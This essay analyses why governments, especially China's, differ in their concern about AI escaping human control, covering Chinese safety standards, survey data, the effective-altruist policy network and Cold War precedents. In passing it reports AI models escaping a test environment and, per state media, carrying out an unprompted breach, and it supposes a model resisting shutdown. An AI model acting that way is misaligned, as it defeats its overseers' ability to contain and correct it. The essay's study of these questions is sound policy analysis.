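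Americans can also believe that technology drives history. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would cost lives. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Many Chinese officials would share their conclusion, though neither man reached it through Marxism.

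Developmentalism alone can therefore explain most of the push for adoption. Marxism adds the beliefs that a machine can only ever be a tool and that its harms come from capitalism. These beliefs could lower a person's estimate of the chance of losing control, whereas developmentalism mainly means there is more to lose by acting on that risk. But the evidence for them comes mostly from philosophy journals, and China's leaders don't talk as if machines always stay under control. Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, which would make little sense if no machine could escape it.

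The doctrine probably has more influence on which remedies Beijing will accept. Safety tests, emergency plans and even halting one dangerous model would all fit the slogan about development and security. A general slowdown would be much harder to justify to officials who have been taught that productive forces ultimately drive social change.

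## Authoritarian rule and the belief that AI can be controlled

When Chinese officials call for safe AI, they may mean AI that cannot escape its operators, or AI that cannot help anyone challenge the Communist Party. The party puts its own hold on power ahead of most other goals. This priority explains a lot about which dangers it tackles first and how openly people can organise against AI, but much less about whether Chinese leaders think AI could escape human control. A preoccupation with power could make them either more or less afraid of that.

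### Two opposite predictions

A ruling party that tolerates no rivals has good reason to fear losing control of AI because, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI that escaped human control would escape the party's control too. Even an accident that engineers eventually contained could weaken the regime. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, wrote in 2006 that the Chernobyl disaster was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse. In *From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance*, Weng Chunlu (2025) uses an AI "Chernobyl accident" to illustrate what China must prevent, and recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. Weng is only a doctoral student, but he studies at the Central Party School, which trains the party's senior officials.

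But the party has succeeded in controlling technology before. In 2000 US President Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing jelly to a wall, and the party went on to build the world's most extensive system of online censorship. Officials who remember this may be unconvinced when foreigners call another technology uncontrollable. The party has also brought technology companies under its control. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, recalls that Jack Ma, co-founder of the technology company Alibaba, disappeared from public view for five years after criticising financial regulators. More recently, the authorities stopped executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta.

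But a government that can control an AI company can't be sure the company can control its model. Suppose a model starts resisting its operators and the government orders the company to shut it down. In a democracy, where companies can challenge orders in court, the company obeys at once 80% of the time, and in an autocracy 99% of the time. If the engineers can still stop the model in only half of all cases, the shutdown succeeds 40% of the time in the democracy and 49.5% in the autocracy. The autocracy does somewhat better, but an official there who looked only at the 99% would greatly overestimate the chance of a successful shutdown.

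Democratic leaders can make a similar mistake. Trump also assumed that authority over people is enough to control AI when he claimed that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail it needs.

### What "secure and controllable" means

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Chinese writers can list very different dangers together. *As Generative AI Speeds Up, How Can We Guard Against New Challenges?* (Ma Jun, 2026), a Global Times report on a cybersecurity conference, lists "ideological infiltration" alongside model defects, privacy leaks and deepfakes. An English-speaking reader would probably treat these as separate political, engineering and criminal problems.

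China's official phrase for what it wants from AI, *anquan kekong* ("secure and controllable"), predates the current AI boom. In 2014 China's banking regulator wanted about 75% of banks' information technology to be secure and controllable by 2019, and foreign suppliers complained that this was a way to shut them out. The worry then was that a foreign company or government might control a Chinese bank's computers, not that the computers would act on their own.

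By July 2026 the phrase also covered runaway AI. Xi made it one of the four points of his Shanghai speech, and two days later Xinhua published a commentary that connected it with preventing loss of control and keeping AI under human control. But the specific dangers the commentary named were biased algorithms, information bubbles and the misuse of data. People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, used the phrase again on 1 December, calling it an increasingly important condition for AI's "high-quality development".

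The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, is just as broad. Tsinghua CISS treats it as the opposite of control and includes cases where something fails to work according to set rules or people's wishes. By that description, a chatbot that criticised Xi would be out of control even if its developers could switch it off immediately.

### Binding rules and voluntary advice

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 addresses loss of control much more directly than the slogans do. Experts convened under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and AI, published it in September 2025. The first version, released a year earlier, mentioned AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control only as an extreme scenario, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Version 2.0 adds practical measures,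 such as kill switches and ways to restore an earlier version of a model.

Sheehan and Singer report that an appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first among its principles, and that the drafters suggest "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the drafters also grade AI risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on a system's purpose, intelligence and scale of use. A highly capable system could therefore receive a high grade even if it never produced banned text.

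Sheehan and Singer think the framework was mainly for a domestic audience, although foreign readers might suspect that the passages on loss of control are there to impress them, since it came out in English as well as Chinese. The regulator released it at China's cybersecurity week instead of waiting for the United Nations meetings a week later, and Chinese officials had already turned parts of the first version into technical standards.

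Some of the other risks in the framework are what one would expect from a government worried about social stability. China Daily reports that the framework's drafters warn that AI is upending conventional views on employment, childbirth and education, and so challenging "the traditional social order".

However, the framework is voluntary, and the binding rules are mainly about content. Wang (2026) explains in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that regulations from 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to follow "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image. New safety standards for generative AI took effect in November 2025, and developers must meet them before they can legally launch a chatbot.

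China Media Project, a research group, reports that these standards require each developer to keep at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly, on 31 risks, starting with violations of core socialist values. In one set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, a model must recognise that advocating human rights can threaten state power. When the researchers asked approved chatbots about sensitive subjects, a model from the company Zhipu replied that Taiwan had no such thing as a "democratization process".

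The February 2024 technical document that preceded the standards helps in estimating how much of the testing is political, because it divides the 31 risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of questions for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
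| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of personal rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The first group contains 8 of the 31 risks, but these include obscenity and false information, so political content makes up at most 26% of the risks. At least 400 of the 2,000 questions, or 20%, must come from that group. Developers choose how to distribute the 870 questions above the minimums, so the group's share of questions could be as high as 64%.

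Loss of control is not among the 31 risks. The 2024 document told developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy or modify itself, but it required no test questions about these behaviors, so a model could pass every test and still be very good at escaping human control.

These rules are good evidence of what the party wants to deal with first, but weaker evidence of what it believes about runaway AI. Chatbots can already produce forbidden sentences, and a company can check a chatbot for them by asking it a list of questions. Testing whether a model would resist shutdown is much harder. Binding rules on this may also be coming. People's Daily reported in August 2026 that the government had commissioned a mandatory national standard for AI agent safety.

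### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration on 13 September 2026. World Journal's *China's State Security Minister Warns* (2026) calls it the highest-level and most detailed account so far of Beijing's views on AI's security risks. The table is based on the long extracts published by JRJ, a Chinese financial news site.

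| Chen's risk | Main example | Source of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Fake videos and cheap, mass-produced rumours | "Hostile forces" |
| Cyberattacks | AI that finds and exploits software flaws | Certain countries and organisations |
| Theft and leaks of secrets | Spies harvesting data; careless use of foreign AI | Foreign intelligence agencies and Chinese users |
| Technological monopoly | Export controls and closed models | An unnamed country, clearly the United States |
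| Disruption of social governance | Opaque algorithms; no one clearly to blame for automated decisions | AI systems and outdated laws |
| Changes in warfare | AI in the conflict between the US, Israel and Iran | Armed forces |

Loss of control is not among Chen's six risks. In five of them, the main danger comes from people using AI or restricting access to it. The other, the risk to social governance, has much to do with how the systems themselves behave, but Chen's concern there is bias, blame and laws that lag behind the technology.

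Chen cited Claude Mythos as a sign of how far AI had advanced hacking tools, not as an example of loss of control, although the model's escape from its test environment would have been an obvious one.

Chen Yixin's remedies begin with the Communist Party's overall leadership and include a platform for monitoring AI, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *China's State Security Minister Chen Yixin Raises Six AI Risks* (2026). Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concluded that Beijing sees AI safety as a contest with adversaries and would not compromise political security for an international agreement, according to World Journal, which cited The New York Times.

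That may be right about Chen's ministry, but his job is to catch spies and stop subversion. The head of the FBI would probably also write mostly about hackers and foreign agents. Chen's essay came out two months after Xi spoke in Shanghai about keeping AI under human control, so it's safer to read it as one ministry's priorities than as the leadership's whole view.

Chinese state media do discuss runaway AI. In an early August commentary on the Hugging Face breach, People's Daily said that OpenAI's models had gone out of control and carried out the attack without instructions. It concluded that rules were not keeping up with the technology, and praised the Chinese model that had helped investigate. An American company's failure is easy to discuss frankly, so a better test would be whether censors allowed the same discussion after a model from DeepSeek or Alibaba escaped.

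### Do Chinese people keep their worries quiet?

In the 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. Wang argues against taking this apparent approval at face value. Censors have removed articles about whether China is becoming an "AI island" and about the danger that AI will lower the quality of creative work. Since 2012 the government has also suppressed most of the independent groups that could turn people's worries into public pressure.

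Her strongest example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University who criticised facial recognition on the Beijing subway in 2019. When she later warned that a national online identity system would give the state too much power, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. But Lao was criticising the state's use of surveillance. A warning that a company's AI might escape everyone's control would challenge the party much less, and state media have published such warnings.

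Censorship could lower the level of worry recorded in polls, either because people hide their worries from interviewers or because they hear too few warnings to start worrying. Researchers can estimate how much people hide with a list experiment. Respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and half of them see a list with an extra, sensitive statement. Researchers estimate the share who agree with that statement from the difference between the two groups' average counts, so nobody has to reveal their opinion of it. Using this method, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found in 2019 that direct questions overstated support for the Chinese government by about 25 percentage points.

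If Chinese respondents exaggerated their approval of AI just as much, the true figure would be about 44% instead of 69%, still nine points above the American figure. The real exaggeration is probably smaller, because criticising AI is less risky than criticising the government. Fear of speaking honestly therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

It is harder to estimate how many people never start to worry about AI. Chinese technology executives rarely speculate in public about where AI is heading, and Wang notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, seldom gives interviews. Americans regularly hear the people who build AI say that it might be catastrophic. A Chinese user who never hears this from a local developer could sincerely tell a pollster that AI is mostly beneficial.

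Wang concedes that people in China do voice worries about jobs and scams, especially when they present them as a matter of responsible governance. In one widely discussed case, a court found that a company had broken the law by firing a man because AI had replaced him. Much of the discussion treated the ruling as a way to protect workers without giving up innovation. The government also restricts some products it considers harmful, such as chatbots that make users emotionally dependent.

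If people in China can discuss losing their jobs to AI, they can probably discuss losing control of it, since mass unemployment could threaten the Communist Party far sooner than a runaway model. This is a serious objection to any claim that censorship hides worry about AI in general. In a well-known 2013 study of Chinese social media posts, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors left a lot of criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together for collective action. Censorship has tightened since then, but a similar rule would explain why Chinese people can complain about AI and cannot organise a campaign against it.

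Wang's argument is therefore most convincing about the lack of organised resistance. China has no independent unions, parents' groups or digital rights organisations to press the government on AI, and without them even widespread worry would have little effect on policy.

### Democracy and acceptance of AI

In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) tested whether political systems and attitudes to AI are related more widely. They used the same Melbourne and KPMG survey, conducted online with 48,340 adults between November 2024 and January 2025, and compared each country's average answers with its score on the Economist Intelligence Unit's 0-to-10 Democracy Index.

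People in more democratic countries accepted AI less, trusted it less and considered it less trustworthy. The table shows how much each average, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed for every additional point in a country's democracy score.

| Attitude | Democracy alone | With controls for population and income | With AI literacy as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.133 | −0.066 | −0.046 |
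| Perceived trustworthiness | −0.173 | −0.104 | −0.068 |
| Trust in AI | −0.179 | −0.093 | −0.044 (not statistically significant) |

The controls for population and income were the share of women, average age, education and GDP per head. AI literacy covered knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and whether people had any training. With all the controls, the association was only a quarter to two-fifths of its original size. A country five points more democratic than another would then score about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower, a small difference.

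The literacy control may remove too much, however, because people rated their own knowledge and skill. If enthusiasts overrate themselves, adjusting for literacy partly adjusts for enthusiasm, which the study was meant to explain. The true association could be closer to the middle column.

Kiss and Rosa-García also found that accounting for democracy reduced the extra acceptance of AI in emerging economies by 35 to 40%. Some of the apparent effect of national wealth may therefore come from political systems. It is hard to be sure, because the full analysis has 11 explanatory variables for only 47 countries.

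The researchers repeated the analysis with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and got similar results. This makes it less likely that AI lowered the democracy scores, as some other researchers suspect it can. But most countries' political systems changed little between 2017 and 2024, so another long-standing difference between countries, such as region or media, could still be the real cause. The study is a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed.

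Unlike Wang, Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque government decisions may find opaque decisions by machines easier to accept. They did not test this against the possibility that censorship keeps people from hearing bad news or reporting their doubts. They also studied acceptance and trust rather than fear of losing control.

### Russia and the Gulf

China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt stood out among the least democratic countries in the data. The link between democracy and lower acceptance remained when Kiss and Rosa-García excluded all four, so a few unusual autocracies do not account for it.

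Saudi Arabia and the Emirates help separate the effect of authoritarian rule from that of wealth, because both are rich and wealth alone would predict wary publics. In the Future Investment Initiative Institute's survey, people in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Morocco were far more hopeful than Europeans about AI and jobs. This fits the idea that authoritarian rule goes with optimism, but heavy state investment in AI could also explain it. In the Emirates, close to nine in ten residents are foreigners, many of whom grew up under other governments and moved there for work, so their attitudes are weak evidence of how living under Emirati rule affects people's views of AI.

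Vladimir Putin's remarks on AI resemble Chen's essay. In 2017 he said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and in 2023 he called foreign dominance of the technology in Russia unacceptable and complained that Western models were biased against Russian culture. But he told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2024 that governments would have to negotiate rules for AI once humanity felt threatened by it. Putin apparently thinks AI could become dangerous to everyone but treats this as a problem for later. Russia is also well behind the leading laboratories, which could explain his lack of urgency just as well as authoritarian rule does.

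## Where AI safety communities are strong and weak

A small, well-funded network in the United States and Britain has spent about twenty years arguing that AI could escape human control. Independent groups in China have little room to campaign about AI. The network's location could explain much of the difference in concern between countries, if governments worry about a danger mainly when people nearby keep explaining it to them. The network helped put loss of control on the British and American agendas in 2023, but it couldn't keep the issue on the American agenda.

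### From bed nets to runaway AI

Effective altruists try to find the uses of their money and time that do the most good. Their movement began around 2010 among philosophers at Oxford, who at first mostly recommended charities that fight diseases such as malaria. The rationalist movement formed at about the same time, online and in the San Francisco Bay Area, among readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts on how to reason about evidence and probability. These readers heard his warnings about superintelligence early, and many people joined both movements.

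Effective altruists came to focus on AI safety largely by calculating how many lives a donation could save. If bed nets save one life for every $5,000, a $1 million donation would save 200 people. If spending the same money on AI safety cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 of today's 8 billion people on average, and far more if future generations count. Many effective altruists found this argument convincing, although its weak point is that nobody can measure that reduction in risk. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, complained that the introductory book *Doing Good Better* concentrated on global health. He and his colleagues now thought global catastrophic risks were more urgent, he wrote in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018).

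The movement also found a very rich backer in Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

### Where the people are

*EA Survey 2024* (Elsey and Moss), the latest survey of effective altruists, shows how unevenly the movement has spread across countries. The second column below gives each country's share of respondents, and the third divides that share by population, with the United States set at 1.

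| Place | Share of respondents | Respondents per head (US = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34.4% | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 1.9 |
| Germany | 7.0% | 0.8 |
| Netherlands | 5.8% | 3.2 |
| Canada | 4.8% | 1.2 |
| Australia | 3.9% | 1.4 |
| All low- and middle-income countries | about 7% | about 0.01 |

An American is roughly a hundred times as likely to appear in the survey as someone in a poorer country. Brazil, India, China and the Philippines supply about half of the 7% of respondents from poorer countries. All the others, including nearly all of Africa and most of Latin America, supply the remaining 3.5%. Japan and every other rich country outside Europe and North America, except Australia, together supply 4 or 5%. The movement's writing is mostly in English, so the survey may miss some people who follow its ideas in other languages, but hardly enough to close a hundredfold gap.

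These numbers are also tiny. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that roughly 1,850 people answered the survey's questions about priorities. If the same people gave their country, the American third is about 640 people. Not every effective altruist takes the survey, but the movement is still too small for its members' own answers to sway a national poll.

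The density of effective altruists doesn't predict public worry either. The Netherlands has three times as many effective altruist respondents per head as the United States, yet in GlobeScan's survey young Dutch people were far less worried than young Americans. Young Indians were as worried as young Americans, although India has hardly any effective altruists. If these communities make a country more fearful, they must do it mainly through officials and experts.

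Counts of organisations are rougher. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations* lists 117 in 16 countries, including a French company whose safety mission the compilers could not confirm. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of people working full-time on AI safety grew from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. By its estimate, the number of technical researchers grew from 300 to 600, and the number of people in policy and other non-technical work grew from 100 to 500.

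China accounts for a much larger share of AI safety research papers than of respondents to the effective altruism survey. Chinese authors contributed to 20% of the most cited AI safety articles, Europeans to 15% and Americans to 58%, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*. The count leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, so it may understate Chinese work. China evidently has AI safety researchers, but very few seem to come from effective altruism.

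Reliable totals of funding by country are hard to find, but one Washington group gives a sense of scale. Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded by a former congressman and partly funded by Coefficient Giving, has 34 employees and probably spends more than $20 million a year, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026). That is about twice the budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

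### Fellows and draft policies in Washington

Congressional offices have few staff who understand AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, trains specialists and helps them get one- or two-year posts in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the specialists' salaries. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures, which is backed by the same couple, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

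In October 2023, Politico brought wide attention to fellows working in the federal government. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was then leading Congress's work on AI, and each of his three main allies on it had a fellow whose salary came from Open Philanthropy. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a commentary on Politico's report, Lazzaro (2023) adds that the fellow in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI.

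Think tanks gave the network a second way in. Jason Matheny studied existential risk at Oxford, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and later ran the RAND Corporation. Open Philanthropy funded both organisations, and several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did the main work on Biden's controls on chip exports, according to Transformer. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.)

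Officials in a hurry often use whatever proposal is already written. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* repeat a friend's advice to be there with a binder when people in power realise they have a problem. RAND seems to have done this. In October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week. He was praising his own organisation to colleagues, so he may have exaggerated its role.

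A post in the right office doesn't guarantee influence. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Horizon says that host offices decide what fellows do and that it doesn't select people for their opinions. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic views of AI.

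This network's support for chip controls may also have hurt its cause abroad. One foundation funded both research on runaway AI and think tanks that wanted to restrict China's access to chips. That funding could have increased concern about runaway AI in Washington while making any Chinese officials who traced it suspicious of the cause.

### Rishi Sunak's taskforce

British advocates needed to persuade fewer people, because a prime minister with a majority can set the agenda alone. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a taskforce on advanced AI models. The taskforce later became the AI Security Institute. Hogarth had published an essay two months before his appointment warning about a race to build "God-like AI". He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built advanced models or safety tools for them, according to the UK government's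 *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023).

*Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), an investigation by the campaign group The Citizens, called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and counted several effective altruists among its members. Byline Times (2023) pointed to David Krueger, one of only two people the taskforce listed as expert researchers. He had studied under Yoshua Bengio and helped Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, get $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy. One research grant is weak evidence that donors steered the taskforce, but it shows how small the circle of researchers and donors was.

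The government dismissed a separate board of eight independent experts who were once supposed to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms, according to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. Sunak was giving most of his attention to catastrophic risk just as the government closed this body, which dealt with everyday harms, though the taskforce did not simply replace it because the two had different jobs. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill acknowledged complaints about the narrow guest list and gloomy focus of the summit that followed, but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

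Sunak also dealt directly with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and got them to promise his government early access to their models, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. It is therefore impossible to say how much of his concern came from effective altruists and how much from the people building AI. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) records that he sought official advice that year on a paid post as a senior adviser to Anthropic, but this was two years too late to explain what he did in 2023.

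### Did donors manufacture the concern?

Many critics argue that donors created alarm about AI that would otherwise hardly exist. People who spoke to Politico feared that talk of long-term risk would distract Congress from rules that could restrain technology companies now. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has a stake.

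*Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (Bitcoin Policy Institute, 2026) blames Chinese state media and "foreign-billionaire dark money". Its accusation that donors are sabotaging Silicon Valley is hard to reconcile with the other accusation, that donors are protecting Silicon Valley from regulation, though the accusers may have different donors in mind.

The worry is much older than Moskovitz's money. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Many scientists who share the worry today, such as Geoffrey Hinton, have no obvious connection with effective altruism. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The 5% is open to challenge, because Grace's organisation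 has received money from effective altruists and most of the researchers she contacted didn't reply, but donors plainly didn't pay thousands of researchers to agree with them.

Bengio is a less clear example because his institute accepted the Open Philanthropy grant. According to figures in Byline Times, it had also received about $10 million from Google between 2016 and 2022. If grants determined his opinions, Google's should have had four times as much influence. But this is evidence against funding explaining his views only if Google wanted him to be reassuring, and some critics believe AI companies profit from alarm.

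Donors may still have decided which worry politicians heard first. People who fear biased hiring software are as sincere as those who fear runaway AI, but they had no comparable foundation paying for Senate staff. The sums were modest by Washington standards. Five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro, about six times what Good Ventures gave Horizon the next year.

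### Why the movement struggled in China

This is partly because its leaders chose to wait. In his 2018 essay, Todd advised against broad outreach in China because first impressions are hard to correct and censors might step in. The first Chinese name for effective altruism suggested great self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology. One translation of "existential risk" was nearly the same as the title of a computer game. He preferred to start with private conversations among a few experts, and thought outreach should wait longest in Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic.

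Chinese law made waiting easier to justify. Foreign charities cannot raise money in China, and a 2017 law on foreign non-governmental organisations still causes many of them serious difficulty, according to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026). A student group at NYU Shanghai ran a course on effective altruism for two terms starting in 2022, but the university's club committee worried about foreign influence and the group stopped.

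In *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023), a writer using the name Lao Mein said that China still had no AI safety field after more than five years of effort. According to Lao Mein, the online forums consisted mostly of expatriates writing in English, and the only significant organisation was Anyuan (Concordia AI in English). Lao Mein also believed that Chinese people consider a wish to change the world childish, so a link with effective altruism damages AI safety.

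Some readers disagreed. One objected that the post offered almost no evidence. Another said that a Chinese magazine had interviewed them about AI safety, and that the interview had drawn more than 100,000 views and only positive comments.

But Lao Mein found that colleagues usually called the danger interesting rather than absurd, and said they would consider a well-paid job working on it. A shortage of jobs and money could therefore explain the small Chinese AI safety community at least as well as a cultural objection to the idea.

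The situation has changed a little since then. Chinese readers can now buy translations of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, according to *Working on global priorities and outreach in China*. The anonymous organisers of Manifund's *EA Community Building Initiative in China* get most of their money from wealthy people in China. They later reported holding more than ten events, typically with about 50 people, and explained on Manifund that people in China view a Chinese organisation more favourably if it has no visible foreign links. One of their donors blamed Todd's essay for holding the movement back. The donor and Todd may both be right, since a louder campaign could have grown faster or led the authorities to shut it down.

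### Laboratories and communities in the same cities

London (6.7%) and the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7%) have more of the survey's respondents than any other cities, and the leading AI laboratories also work there. Comparing Britain or the United States with India or Brazil therefore can't show whether officials became worried because they were close to the laboratories or because they were close to the AI safety community.

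The two are also hard to separate because people and money move between them, so a single warning to a senator about loss of control can come from both. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and the funder's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Recent alumni of GovAI, a research centre with roots in Oxford, have gone to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the AI Security Institute.

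China partly separates the effect of being close to laboratories from the effect of having a safety community, because it has strong laboratories and very few effective altruists. In July 2026, Chinese developers still seemed to treat safety mostly as compliance and to talk less about runaway AI than American developers did. This suggests that closeness to laboratories is not enough, which counts in favour of the community explanation. But Xi Jinping mentioned loss of control that same month without a sizeable effective altruist movement to prompt him, which counts against it.

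Washington is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that the size of a country's AI safety community determines its government's concern. The US had the most effective altruists of any country in the 2024 survey, and Washington's share of respondents had been rising for years. Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic offices. Yet Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025.

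A defender of the explanation can answer that another network had more influence. Transformer traces Trump's main AI appointees to a circle of investors and companies around Andreessen Horowitz, Peter Thiel and Scale AI. One appointee, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman also launched a political fund for elections that raised over $100 million, about five times what Americans for Responsible Innovation probably spends in a year.

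On this view, ministers and presidents tend to believe the experts they appoint, so governments' concern about losing control of AI depends on which network supplies those experts. That fits Washington before and after 2025 much better than an explanation based on the number of effective altruists. But voters chose Trump for reasons that had little to do with AI, so the size of the AI safety community cannot explain why its rivals staffed the White House.

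The community also had some success. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan, championed by Senator Ted Cruz, to stop states from regulating AI. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* credit Americans for Responsible Innovation with defeating Cruz, but a vote that lopsided must have had many other causes, including states' dislike of losing their powers.

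## How scientists carry concern from one country to another

Campaigners have little freedom to press the Chinese government on AI, but scientists in China can talk to foreign colleagues and to their own officials. A small group of them did both for several years, and in February 2025 they launched a Chinese counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. Concern about AI may spread between countries through experts whom governments already trust. This explains how the idea of losing control spread among Beijing's advisers much better than it explains what China's leaders thought of it.

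### Why officials turn to experts

This explanation draws on the political scientist Peter Haas's theory of epistemic communities, which he set out in *Introduction* (1992), the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject. He defines an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Members of a single profession may not qualify, since two economists can use the same methods but disagree about what causes inflation.

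The ozone layer is one of his examples. Ministers could not tell for themselves whether chemicals from fridges and spray cans were destroying it. Atmospheric chemists believed the chemicals were, and wanted governments to phase them out. A worried minister who asked for help would get both an explanation and a proposed policy from these chemists.

Haas thinks officials often need a crisis before they notice how little they understand, though an alarming scientific report can have the same effect. Experts can then keep their influence by joining advisory boards and regulatory agencies.

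Researchers disagree about why leaders listen to scientists. Some think uncertain leaders defer to whoever offers credible technical advice. Others think leaders accept only advice that helps them do what they already wanted. On the second view, a president who wants a seat at international meetings on AI might welcome AI safety experts without sharing their fears.

Expert knowledge doesn't always bring governments together. American and British regulators looked at much the same evidence but reached opposite conclusions about whether the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin cause cancer. Haas notes that in talks on international commodity agreements, experts came to believe that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most research on the theory looks at groups of scientists, one case at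 a time. Scholars who choose cases in which experts seem to have mattered will learn little about how often experts fail.

### How American scientists persuaded Soviet ones

Nuclear arms control is the best precedent for AI. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the idea to an American epistemic community made up of several factions, united mainly by opposition to their rivals. Adler credits this community with helping to work out American negotiating positions and passing its ideas to the Soviet Union, so experts can evidently have influence together even when they disagree about a lot.

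One of those ideas was that defences against nuclear missiles are dangerous. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 800 of the other's. The victim could still fire back 200, which should be enough to deter the attack. If both countries build defences that can stop 200 missiles, none of those would get through, and each country would have a reason to strike first in a crisis. The obvious remedy is to build more missiles, which speeds up the arms race.

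American scientists pressed this argument on Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash Conferences, unofficial meetings that began in 1957 with money from the Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton. Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces*, his 1999 book on such networks, that they had an important influence on Moscow. Rani checks his account step by step in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the argument in January 1964 but became more receptive later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans.

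Soviet political leaders took longer to persuade. At a summit in June 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, who answered that defence was moral and attack was not. But in 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side to defend only two sites.

Soviet leaders probably listened for several reasons. Years of meetings had convinced Soviet scientists that the Americans sincerely thought limits would benefit both countries, while Kosygin could hardly assume that McNamara was sincere. The scientists were prestigious and had connections to the handful of people who decided arms policy. Those leaders also already wanted an agreement with Washington for other reasons when the argument reached them.

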